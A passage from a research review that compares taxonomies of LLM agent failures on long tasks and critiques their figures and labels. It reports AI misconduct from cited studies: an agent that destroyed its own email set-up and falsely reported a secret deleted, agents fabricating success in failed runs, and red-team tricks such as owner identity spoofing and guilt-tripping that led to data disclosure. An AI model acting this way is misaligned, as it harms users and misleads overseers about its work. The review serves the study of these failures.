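On the robot tasks, the judge classed 74 of the 78 failures as planning errors, so the mix of failure types had little room to shift, even though success fell from over 90% to under 10%. This is partly because the model wrote a complete plan before the simulator carried out any of it. The model received no results along the way, so it had no growing history to lose track of, and a bad plan was almost the only way to fail.

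The OS runs have the most varied mix of failures and account for 64% of the total. Memory limitation makes up 24.6% of GPT-5-mini's failures there, which is surprising because the OS examples in the appendix run for a dozen steps or fewer. In three of these examples, the agent starts counting the files in the system directory /etc. One does so at its fourth step, and the paper labels this "history error accumulation" and describes reasoning that had gradually drifted from the task. But since three runs make the same odd jump, a shared cause is more likely, such as an example in the prompt or a leftover sub-task.

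Several of the published figures also conflict. The paper reports that memory limitation, forgetting and false assumption together make up 27.5% of all failures, but it gives 20.8% for one model and 6.6% for the other, and no average of those two can exceed 20.8%. The 27.5% is close to their sum, so the two shares may have been added by mistake. Claude's shares add up to about 102%. One caption attributes the same counts to GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older models that the description of the experiments doesn't mention.

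### HORIZON's examples from *Agents of Chaos*

Wang and colleagues match each category to an incident that they attribute to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), to show that the categories also apply outside benchmarks. In that study, six agents ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to email, chat, a command line and stored memory. Twenty researchers tried to trick or break the agents.

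| Incident in HORIZON | HORIZON's category | Closest case title in *Agents of Chaos* |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent Modification | Environment | None |
| Forwarded Inbox | Instruction | Disclosure of Sensitive Information |
| Infinite Loop | Planning error | Waste of Resources (Looping) |
| Identity Hijack | False assumption | Owner Identity Spoofing |
| Policy Override | Catastrophic forgetting | None |
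| Guilt Trip | History error accumulation | Probably Agent Harm |
| Storage Exhaustion | Memory limitation | Denial-of-Service (DoS) |

Two of the incidents match none of the 16 case titles. In Concurrent Modification, a syncing program moves folders while an agent is reorganising them. The HORIZON paper presents this first as a real incident and then immediately as "a conceptual illustration". Policy Override matters more because it is the paper's only reported example of forgetting in a real deployment. A user tells an email agent never to answer requests from outside the organisation, and hundreds of turns later it answers one, although the instruction is still in its context. If this incident is also an illustration, the paper has no field evidence of forgetting.

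Forwarded Inbox does have a source, but the source gives different details. Wang and colleagues write that the agent refused to "share" some emails and then agreed to "forward" them, so it treated two equivalent instructions differently. In Shapira and colleagues' case summary, the agent refused a direct request for a social security number and then released the whole email that contained it. Those requests are not equivalent, and the agent apparently failed to notice, or to act on, what the email contained.

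The remaining long-task examples fit their categories poorly. In Guilt Trip, an agent refuses a request several times and eventually gives in to emotional pressure. This is classed as history error accumulation, which requires an early mistake that persists, but the early refusals were correct. In Storage Exhaustion, agents keep saving large attachments until the mail server stops working. Wang and colleagues blame a lack of persistent memory, but OpenClaw agents have a long-term memory file and daily logs, and nothing in the description suggests that information had dropped out of the context.

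The length of these runs is also unclear. The agents were online for two weeks, but Shapira and colleagues report that people initiated most of their actions and that scheduled tasks often failed to start. In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent belonging to someone else to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the online mailbox. The incident took one conversation and could have happened on the first day. Shapira and colleagues were looking for proof that such failures exist and did not try to estimate how often they occur.

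### Long tasks as a cluster of their own

Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) treat long-task failure as a separate category in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They merged more than sixty error categories from 27 papers, covering 19 benchmarks, into six clusters: tool use, planning, long-horizon degradation, multi-agent coordination, safety, and measurement validity. They describe the work as a narrative synthesis and acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently. Nobody has labelled traces with the six clusters, so there are no counts or kappa values for them.

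Part of the evidence for the long-horizon cluster comes from METR, an organisation that times human experts on tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. Its 2025 study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that models succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than four hours. Newer models do better. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks of more than four hours. The decline in success on longer tasks is hard to attribute to length alone, because tasks that take experts longer are usually also more difficult.

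*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-based WebAgents* (2025) provides better evidence because it changes the interaction history while keeping the task the same. As Albayaydh and colleagues summarise it, success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the history was longer, even though the necessary information was still in the context. The agents mostly failed because they lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. These failures resemble HORIZON's forgetting, and the result comes much closer than any count of labels to showing that long-horizon failures have a distinct cause.

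The evidence from coding agents is weaker than the synthesis suggests. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) found that agents in long conversations re-read files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had failed. Albayaydh and colleagues say that the deterioration accelerates with length, but they also report a loss of roughly 3–5% of efficiency for every 50% increase in length. At that rate, a conversation ten times as long loses only about 16–25% of efficiency, and each additional message reduces efficiency by less than the one before.

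They also argue that the chance of an error-free run falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, because an agent can rarely detect and undo a mistake made deep in a run. This does not follow. If an agent can never recover, its success rate falls exactly as a constant error rate predicts, and any ability to recover would slow the fall. For success to fall faster, the error rate has to rise during the run, as the web-agent result suggests it might.

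The line between long-horizon failures and planning failures is also unclear. Albayaydh and colleagues put TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day travel itineraries, under planning. They list several causes of failure on it, including agents losing focus on the overall task while pursuing part of it and losing track of constraints as these multiply. Losing track of the objective is also the main symptom they report for long web tasks. The same behaviour therefore falls in the planning cluster for one benchmark and the long-horizon cluster for another, apparently because the benchmarks were designed to test different things.

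### Length as an exhausted budget

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on seven existing benchmarks through one shared harness, the software that passes instructions to a model and executes its actions. They divide failures into decision-level and execution-level errors, so failures on long tasks are not a top-level class. They address length in the settings, which limit each agent to 20 steps. Some reported averages exceed this limit, such as 34.6 steps for DeepSeek-V3.2 on telecom customer-service tasks, so either the limit did not apply everywhere or they counted steps in more than one way.

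A step limit affects inefficient agents first, whatever the length of the task. On web shopping tasks, Llama-2-70B averaged 21.0 steps and GPT-3.5-Turbo 4.2, though their scores were almost equal (54.9% and 56.5%). A label such as "ran out of steps" therefore identifies long runs, not necessarily long tasks.

Recording that a run hit its step limit also doesn't explain why the agent was still going. In one of HORIZON's web examples, the agent had already found the total of a cancelled order, but it kept leaving the page to open the video games category until it reached a 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues label this history error accumulation, although their judge counted no such failures on the web. A scheme that recorded only how the run ended would classify it as an exhausted budget. A low limit also stops the agent before any failure that needs hundreds of steps can develop, which makes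 it less suitable for studying long runs.

The harness can matter as much as the step limit. On τ-bench's retail tasks, which simulate customer service, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0%. With the shared harness, Zhu and colleagues measured 28.7% for GPT-4o and 55.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A change of harness that can reverse the order of two models can probably also change which failures they produce, so two studies with different harnesses and step limits could find different mixes of failures on the same tasks.

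In Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, the budget is memory. Their agents work through a fixed sequence of database, OS and knowledge-graph tasks, the last of which involve queries to a network of linked facts. Each task is fairly short: the OS tasks need 9 to 12 commands and the knowledge-graph tasks 2 to 9 steps. What grows is the prompt, because the researchers add the records of earlier successful runs for the agent to learn from. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success changed as follows:

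| Earlier runs in the prompt | Database | OS | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% | Out of memory |
| 32 | 77% | 42% | Out of memory |
| 64 | 78% | 44% | Out of memory |

"Out of memory" here is a result of the experiment, not a category of agent failure. It also differs from HORIZON's memory limitation, in which the agent continues without information it needs.

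The OS column is more informative about long runs. The tasks stayed the same length, but the agent did no better with 32 earlier runs in the prompt than with none. With 500 OS tasks, a fall from 50% to 42% is probably not chance, though it comes from one small model and the database results kept improving. Zheng and colleagues attribute the fall to irrelevant material and limits on context length. Performance improved when they divided the earlier runs into groups, had the model answer with each group separately, and took a vote. This fits their explanation, although voting over several answers often helps even when the prompts are short.

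## Whether the categories name causes or symptoms

Whether a failure taxonomy can show that long runs have their own causes of failure depends on whether its categories describe causes or symptoms. In *LifelongAgentBench*, a longer prompt appeared to make an agent worse at operating-system tasks, but an annotator reading one of the failed runs would see only a wrong command. The annotator would label the failure as a wrong command, and the failure counts would not reflect the length of the prompt.

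Some categories describe how a failure looks in the trace. An annotator can recognise step repetition, for instance, without knowing why the agent repeated itself. Other categories name the part of the agent where the failure arose, such as its memory, planning or action. AgentErrorTaxonomy, from *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn from Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), groups errors this way. A category can also identify the origin of a failure, meaning the fault without which the run would have succeeded.

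Classifying a failure as a memory failure doesn't explain its cause, because the agent may have lost an instruction or ignored one it still had, as in HORIZON's "forgetting" category. Annotators must also infer this classification from the text and tool calls in a trace, because they cannot inspect the agent's memory.

### One purchase under four schemes

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy only new items. The agent searches, compares products and opens dozens of pages, then adds a renewed (refurbished) item to the basket. The labels below are this report's own, based on each scheme's published definitions.

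| Scheme | Label | What the annotator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Disobey task specification | The instruction and the item chosen |
| HORIZON | Catastrophic forgetting if the instruction was still in the context, memory limitation if it had dropped out | What the context window contained at the time |
| TRAIL | Instruction Non-compliance or Context Handling Failures | Whether the agent disregarded the instruction or forgot it |
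| Rahman and colleagues | "Ignored a constraint" (planning) or "constraint drift" (memory) | Whether the agent had applied the instruction earlier in the run |

MAST's label is the easiest to assign, but an agent that bought a renewed item on the first page it opened would get the same label. HORIZON's labels name a cause, but its worked examples always check for broken constraints before forgetting, so this purchase would probably be labeled an instruction failure.

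The trace may help an annotator identify the cause. If the agent had skipped renewed items on earlier pages, it had evidently understood the instruction and later stopped applying it. If it had not come across one before, the annotator could only guess. The agent might also have remembered the instruction but overlooked the word "renewed" in the listing.

### MAST's labels and the causes behind them

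MAST's definitions mostly describe behaviour, although Cemri and colleagues present it as a way to reach the root causes of failure. An agent that needlessly repeats completed steps gets the label "step repetition" whether it has lost the record of those steps, misread their results or found nothing else to try. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can produce similar behaviour. For example, when an agent lacks information it needs, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored it, or the system may have lost part of the conversation. MAST has a failure mode for each of these, but annotators have to infer which one applies.

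Some MAST modes also tend to occur in the same runs, with correlations of up to 0.63. One mode in such a pair might lead to the other, or both might follow from a fault that neither describes. The model that labelled most of the traces may also have tended to mark them together. Labels for whole runs cannot distinguish these explanations, because they do not record which behaviour came first.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones is a better check. A behaviour that is just as common in successful runs is unlikely to explain much of the failure. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs on ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations. The agents had to diagnose faults in cloud services from logs, metrics and alerts. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, give more detailed figures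 for the same three models, apparently from the same runs:

| Mode | Model | Failed runs with the mode | Successful runs with the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect verification | Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Incorrect verification | Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| Incorrect verification | GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |
| Step repetition | Gemini-3-Flash | 59% | 71% |

Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps more often in its successful runs than in its failed ones, and Sebin and colleagues found repetition in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. So step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, is a poor guide to why these agents failed.

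The two publications give different reasons why repetition did so little harm. Sebin and colleagues suggest that an agent may query the same metric several times to see whether a service is recovering. Jha and colleagues found no productive re-analysis in their traces, where most repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent resent uncorrected. Jha and colleagues' explanation fits the set-up better, because their agents worked from a saved snapshot of an incident, where a repeated query returns the same data.

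Incorrect verification separates failed runs from successful ones much more clearly, but this is partly because of how it is defined. Jha and colleagues define it as validating erroneous output, so the output must already contain an error. The label may therefore mark the last stage of a failure that began elsewhere. Sebin and colleagues classify it inconsistently, first as the most prominent fatal flaw and later as a flaw agents can recover from.

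Jha and colleagues also list overall shares for all 14 modes and present them as rates in their own traces. These shares almost exactly match those that Cemri and colleagues published for the multi-agent corpus, including 15.7% for step repetition. Jha and colleagues also attribute 32.3% of failures to misalignment between agents, although the agent in the IT tests seems to have worked alone. The figures probably come from the original corpus and so don't measure failures in IT work.

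Lost conversation history is the failure mode most relevant to long runs. Sebin and colleagues found it in 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 7% of Kimi-K2's, but in none of Gemini-3-Flash's. They say GPT-OSS-120B forgot the original alerts as its traces grew longer, which is plausible, but they do not give rates by trace length.

The label "abandoned plan" can cover both causes that depend on length and causes that don't. Jha and colleagues report that o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 each abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases. They suggest that an agent may fail to update its plan when new evidence arrives, forget earlier steps as the context grows, or decide too soon that it has found the cause. Only forgetting is directly tied to a growing history. Jha and colleagues do not break the cases down by reason, so their count cannot show how many plans the agents abandoned because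 of a long history.

### Locating the failure that decided the run

Annotators can get closer to the origin of a failure by ignoring errors the agent recovered from. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) divided tasks into subtasks, such as retrieving a customer's reservation or finding the cheapest alternative flight. In each failed trace, they labelled the first subtask that went wrong, leaving out errors that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome. Their 142 failed traces came from airline and retail customer service, file management, customer-relations data and medical records.

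They arrived at six failure modes:

- failing to find necessary information
- losing track of one's position in the environment
- processing a tool's output wrongly
- breaking a rule of the business, or wrongly treating a permitted action as forbidden
- failing to follow the user's instructions
- running out of turns or tokens

The renewed item would count as a failure to follow the user's instructions, so knowing where a run first went wrong doesn't explain why it did. Running out of turns is also more a symptom than a cause. In the retail tasks, it happened because agents had long exchanges with the user or repeatedly fetched item details.

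Song and colleagues then tested one possible cause. When an agent had failed at a simple operation, such as averaging a list of times, they gave the model only the information essential to that operation, and it consistently got the answer right. They conclude that other material in the context had distracted it. But the model also no longer had to decide what to calculate and from which data, so the test changed more than the amount of text. These tasks had limits of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens, so if distraction was the cause, it can occur in runs much shorter than those in *Vending-Bench*.

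Song and colleagues also changed the environments to prevent particular failures. By default, the medical tool returned only part of a patient's records, and agents often treated that part as complete. When they made the tool report how many records remained, GPT-4.1's navigation failures fell from ten in 30 tasks to none. But four runs then ran out of tokens, where none had before, and the number of failed tasks fell only from 11 to 5. The navigation failures had hidden other obstacles later in the tasks. This is a problem for defining a failure's origin as the fault without which the run would have succeeded, because some runs would have failed even without the navigation failure.

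The error that decides a failure can also come well before any visible sign of trouble. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In each run, they marked the error that determined the failure (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The median run length was 27 steps.

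In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without producing any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the deciding errors into nine types. The most common was acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%), followed by a lack of necessary knowledge (24.0%). The renewed item would probably fall under "specification neglect" (14.9%), which covers both requirements the agent ignored and ones it forgot. Forgetting might become more common in long runs, but this category doesn't separate it from ignoring.

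Neglected requirements are also hard to recognise from behaviour alone. For example, adding a renewed item to a basket looks like ordinary shopping to anyone who hasn't seen the instruction. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the beginnings of runs and asked whether each was already past recovery. Among the unrecoverable runs that involved ignored requirements, the model identified 3% when given only the task's name and 22% when also given the core requirements.

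Half of the deciding errors had happened by step 7, before much history could build up. This is evidence against length as the usual cause, at least in these tasks. However, the study may underrepresent longer tasks, because Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, then kept only tasks with a complete run from each of the 21 combinations of model and agent software.

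Annotators reached kappa values of 0.78 to 0.94, but they started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have steered them towards the same answers. Identifying the deciding error is also a judgement made in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues note that they call a run unrecoverable only because the agent did not recover, not because recovery was impossible.

Much of what annotators see in a failed run happens after the point of no recovery. In 15% of the failed runs, the agent mainly kept trying the same unsuccessful approach, and in 24% it mainly repaired the wrong problem. Agents fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery. "Step repetition" would be an accurate label for many of these runs, but it would describe what the agent did after it could no longer recover.

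### Separate labels for origin and appearance

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* gives each failure several labels, which record who or what was responsible, the type of failure, the stage of work, and the ability involved. If an agent keeps retrying a failed tool call because it is ignoring the error message, the agent is at fault and the ability involved is self-regulation. If its request was valid but the outside service had changed, the fault lies outside the agent. MAST could label both loops as step repetition.

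*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* derives its 65 failure types from 397 failures reported in research papers and 1,196 reported on GitHub. Two people independently labelling samples of these failures reached a kappa of 0.65 on the GitHub sample and 0.72 on the sample from papers. This is good agreement for so many types, probably in part because GitHub discussions often include the developers' own diagnosis and the fix, whereas annotators reading a trace have to work out the cause themselves.

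By the paper's mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. That figure is uncertain, because separate judgements of 50 failures matched the mapping in only 36. Like MAST's stages, the scheme doesn't distinguish early from late steps in a long run, so an agent's third retry and its three-hundredth both belong to "iterative execution and refinement". GitHub reports may also miss slow drift, which is harder to notice than a crash.

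In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a cause of failure that would be specific to long runs. Their agents explore simulated worlds to discover hidden rules, such as how each of five letters on a grid affects a score. Runs average more than 60 tool calls in the standard version and more than 400 in the heaviest. Luo and colleagues separate the visible errors from two underlying causes. One is a gap in the model's basic abilities, which could affect a task of any length. The other is "in-context locking", in which an agent gets stuck on its early assumptions or habits and stops adapting. Locking requires some history, so it could plausibly be a distinct cause of long-horizon failures.

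The statistical evidence for locking is weak. Luo and colleagues measured token entropy, which indicates how uncertain a model is about the next word fragment. For GLM-4.5, median entropy fell during the runs and rose slightly at the end, when the model wrote its final answer. The fall could mean that the agent was stuck in a habit, that it had learned how its environment works, or that it kept writing tool calls in the same format. Comparing the entropy of successful and failed runs would help distinguish these explanations.

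Luo and colleagues also argue that length is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the individual rules. When they increased the number of hidden rules from one to five, GLM-4.5's score fell from 34.4% of the maximum to 5.6%. But each rule is worth 20 points, so the maximum rose from 20 to 100. The agent averaged about 6.9 points with one rule and 5.6 with two, three, four or five, so it discovered roughly the same amount regardless of how many rules there were. Locking could produce this pattern, but so could a tendency to stop exploring too soon.

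### Root and cascade faults in 2,518 traces

Rahman and colleagues provide the largest set of labels that separates original mistakes from their consequences. Of their 2,518 traces, 1,851 come from Terminal-Bench, 565 from versions of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, and 102 from BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. In the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench traces, they classified 6,967 mistakes as either root faults, which are new mistakes, or cascade faults, which follow from earlier ones. They also released 1,423 of the traces as TRAVERSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can find an agent's first mistake.

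A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision (merely reading a file does not qualify), the decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each trace. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, and a third annotator settled disagreements. A Gemini model then read each trace with its mistakes marked, assigned each mistake to one of the codebook's 88 categories, and classified it as a root or a cascade fault.

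The last column below multiplies the number of mistakes in each family by the share that were root faults.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root share | Approximate number of root faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning and inference | 10.8% | 69% | 520 |
| Tool and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 360 |
| Metacognition | 4.3% | 19% | 60 |
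| Termination | 2.7% | 62% | 120 |
| Verification and testing | 2.6% | 43% | 80 |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% | 50 |
| Memory and context | 1.2% | 74% | 60 |
| Output and formatting | 0.9% | 68% | 40 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that faulty actions are mostly symptoms, while reasoning and planning errors start failures. Of the first mistakes, 46% were reasoning or planning errors and 24% were action errors, which supports this conclusion. But action errors are so common that they still account for more root faults than any other single family. Fixing all of an agent's reasoning would therefore leave many errors that did not stem from reasoning.

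The root shares also partly reflect how the codebook defines its categories. "Repeated same action" means rerunning a failed action without a meaningful change, so it nearly always follows an earlier mistake. "False assumption" describes the kind of error that starts a chain of errors. Metacognition has the lowest root share, probably because its main categories include failing to change approach after recognising trouble.

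The two judge models agreed on root or cascade labels with a kappa of 0.64, close to their 0.66 for families and well above their 0.30 for single categories. Random disagreement would usually make families look more alike, so a gap as large as the one between 35% for action and 69% for reasoning is unlikely to be noise. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Both judges were Gemini models, so they may share a bias, such as tending to treat actions as consequences. The human kappas don't address this, because they measure agreement only on whether there was a mistake and where the first one occurred.

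Memory matters most for long runs, but its 74% root share rests on 86 mistakes. Its 1.2% share of all mistakes is probably too low, because the codebook spreads memory problems across several families. It puts failing to use evidence gathered earlier under reasoning, and dropping needed history under tool and environment. "Long-horizon drift", defined as losing coherence over a long chain of steps, is also a reasoning category. For the renewed item, the judge would decide whether the mistake counted towards planning, which has 1,674 cases, or memory, which has 86.

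Regrouping the relevant categories would be an unreliable remedy because agreement on single categories is 0.30. The category "retrieval failure", which is very close to HORIZON's forgetting, covers cases where the agent fails to retrieve information that is in its context. The judge never assigned it. Such failures may be rare, or the judge may have put them under "ignored evidence" or "constraint drift".

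Root faults make up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last, so late mistakes are more often cascade faults, which result from earlier ones. Errors in finishing or checking the work appear mainly in the last third, and Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures "that a long run alone produces". The timing does not show this, because agents also check their work and declare it finished at the end of short runs.

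A first mistake does not always explain a failure. In 343 runs the agent made a mistake and still solved the task. Another 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed, had no single decisive mistake, and Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. These failures may be the best place to look for drift specific to long runs, but an analysis of first mistakes has to leave them out.

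### Repairing a step and rerunning the task

To establish that a particular step caused a failure, a researcher would have to restore the agent and its environment to their state just before the step, replace the step with a correct one, and let the agent continue. The same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the researcher would need many repaired runs and as many unrepaired runs from the same point. If 14 of 20 repaired runs succeeded but only 2 of 20 unrepaired ones did (invented figures), the step clearly contributed to the failure. The replacement should correct only the mistake, because a step that also gave away part of the solution could make a run succeed even if the original step hadn't caused the failure.

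To test whether the long run caused the mistake, one could restart the shopping agent just before it chose the renewed item, keeping the instruction and the current page but removing the dozens of earlier pages. If the agent then chose a new item more often, the long history had contributed to the mistake. If it still chose the renewed item, it more likely misread the listing.

Some of the studies come close to such tests. Jha and colleagues changed the order in which agents examined the evidence, without adding any, so that the agents followed paths from the symptoms to the root cause. The share of incidents that agents diagnosed correctly in most attempts rose by 14–70%, depending on the model. The order evidently matters, but choosing a good one required already knowing the root cause. Luo and colleagues cleared an agent's history when it neared the context limit and had the agent reread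 its own notes. They report that this worked better than allowing more steps. The result is consistent with in-context locking, but also with an agent that copes badly with too much text.

Benchmarks that run in containers (isolated copies of a computer system) make it fairly easy to restore an earlier state. *Vending-Bench* could probably allow this too, because the whole business is simulated. In a trial with real customers, such as *Project Vend*, nobody can reset the customers' memories, so the causes of failures will remain largely a matter of interpretation.

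## Goal abandonment

Goal abandonment, in which an agent stops pursuing a goal that is unmet and still attainable, can look much like several other outcomes in a trace. Suppose a user asks an agent to find five suppliers of compostable cups costing under 10p each and list them in a spreadsheet. The run could end in any of these ways:

| What the agent does | What it is | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
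| Finds two suppliers, writes that the project is over and ignores further prompts, with more suppliers on the page it has open | Goal abandonment | It stops although it could have gone on |
| Moves over hundreds of steps from cups to packaging in general, then to news about recycling | Goal drift | It keeps working, but its aim has gradually changed |
| Lists five makers of cup-printing machines | Answering the wrong question | It never pursued the assigned goal |
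| Counts one supplier twice and reports that the list is complete | Stopping early in the belief that the task is done | It thinks it has met the goal |
| Rejects expensive cups at first, but later adds two suppliers at 14p | Losing one constraint | It still looks for suppliers but no longer applies the price limit |
| Finds after a thorough search that only three firms sell at that price, reports this and stops | Justified giving up | The goal is unattainable |

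To tell abandonment from a mistaken belief that the task is done, an annotator has to know what the agent believed when it stopped. The agent's reasoning may show this, but Rahman and colleagues note that OpenHands, one of the agent frameworks in their corpus, does not expose explicit reasoning. An annotator of OpenHands traces would have to infer the belief from the agent's actions and messages.

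Annotators can judge whether a goal was attainable by the facts or by what the agent knew. If a fourth and fifth supplier existed but a thorough search missed them, the agent gave up on an attainable goal for good reasons. Rahman and colleagues judge each step on the evidence available at the time, so they would probably not count this as a mistake. An agent that quits because of a conclusion its evidence doesn't support still makes a mistake by that standard.

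### How the schemes label these cases

Applying the published definitions to the six cases gives roughly these labels:

| Case | MAST | TRAIL | HORIZON | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal abandonment | Premature termination | Goal Deviation | Depends on why the agent stopped | "Gave up too early" |
| Goal drift | Task derailment | Goal Deviation | Catastrophic forgetting or history error accumulation | "Drifted off task" |
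| Wrong question | Task derailment | Incorrect Problem ID | Instruction | "Misread the goal" |
| Belief that the task is done | Premature termination or incorrect verification | No category for stopping early | False assumption | "Premature 'done'" |
| One lost constraint | Disobey task specification | Instruction Non-compliance or Context Handling Failures | Catastrophic forgetting or memory limitation | "Constraint drift" |
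| Justified giving up | None, though premature termination fits if read literally | None | None | None |

MAST's task derailment category covers both misreading a task and gradually losing sight of its purpose, so a count of derailments would not distinguish an unnecessary subtraction from a week of drift. Its example, the maths exchange about goats and cows, is too short to show gradual loss. The AG2 conversations that Cemri and colleagues used to build the scheme came from GSM-Plus, a benchmark of maths problems, so annotators had little chance to see an agent lose its goal over hundreds of steps.

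TRAIL more clearly separates misreading a task from deviating from it. Deshpande and colleagues classify misunderstandings of the task as Incorrect Problem ID, and they describe Goal Deviation as a distraction followed by poor recovery. The distraction may come from a badly configured environment or the agent's own hallucination. This could describe an agent that gives up after forming a false belief, but an agent that instead carried on with a different task would get the same label.

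Deshpande and colleagues also regard goal deviation as easier to recover from than a failed call to an outside service. That may hold for the short runs they studied, but it is less obviously true of an agent that has decided its whole assignment is over.

HORIZON has no category for an agent that stops pursuing its goal. Its forgetting category would often not fit, because an agent can stop while still remembering the goal. An annotator would have to classify whatever led the agent to stop, perhaps a false assumption or a bad plan.

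The codebook by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to separating all the cases. It defines "gave up too early" as abandoning the task prematurely without claiming success, whereas "premature 'done'" requires the agent to declare the task complete. Both belong to the small termination family, so giving up accounted for at most 2.7% of mistakes if the judge followed the codebook's classification. An exact figure would mean little because the two judge models agreed poorly on individual categories.

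In most benchmarks, giving up also shortens the run, as it apparently did for GPT-4o in *TheAgentCompany*. Sorting such runs by steps taken would therefore place abandonment mainly among the short ones, even if the tasks were long. Abandonment appears as a long-run failure only when the environment keeps running after the agent quits.

### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Goal drift is easier to measure than abandonment if every action shows which goal the agent is serving. Arike and colleagues arranged this by having each agent manage a portfolio for a fictional firm. The system prompt instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock suited one goal or the other. At each step, which represented one trading quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell.

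In the first test, the agent faced 30 steps of pressure towards the other goal. It received critical news articles, emails from unhappy stakeholders and distracting technical questions. Once it started to drift, it also received articles praising the new direction. None of the messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

In the second test, goal switching, Arike and colleagues told the agent to pursue the other goal temporarily and return to its assigned goal once it had met a condition, such as the fund reaching a certain size. The temporary phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, and they scored the 10 steps after it. They ran this test with and without added pressure.

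They measured drift in two ways, through what the agent bought and through what it failed to sell:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b).$$

φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its assigned goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio still in stocks suited to the temporary goal. The subscript e marks the test run, and b marks a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal. If the agent invested 80% of its budget in the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, it drifted by 0.2 through its actions. Scores were averages over 20 pairs of runs.

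Both scores measure how far an agent departed from its goal, so neither identifies abandonment. An agent that stopped buying altogether would have a φ of 0 in the test run, as would one that spent everything on the wrong stocks. A researcher would have to read the trace to find out whether an agent had taken up another goal or none.

| Model | Pressure alone, assigned goal profit, basic prompt | Goal switching |
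|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | No drift through actions in 240 runs; 0.72 through inaction after 64 steps with pressure |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | More drift after longer temporary phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Without pressure, almost none through actions but a growing amount through inaction |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after 16 steps, even without pressure |

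Under pressure, drift fell significantly for every model when the prompt described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, had drifted most with the basic profit prompt and responded most to the stronger one. When the assigned goal was low emissions, scores with the basic prompt were only 0.25 to 0.37.

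Drift in the goal-switching test grew with the length of the temporary phase, which averaged about 3,000 tokens at 2 steps and 91,000 at 64 steps. Arike and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Its purchases fit this conclusion, but its holdings do not. It scored 0.72 on holdings, which means it kept most of the stocks that the prompt had explicitly told agents to sell.

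At the end of each run, the researchers also asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal or a mixture of the two goals, even though it had failed to sell the old stocks. An agent can therefore state its goal correctly and still not act on it, so "forgetting" would be a misleading label for this failure.

The word "drift" also applies only loosely to goal switching. The agent enters the scored phase holding the wrong stocks because it followed instructions to buy them. A high score means it failed to change course, which is closer to inertia than to a gradual departure.

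### Why drift grew with the history

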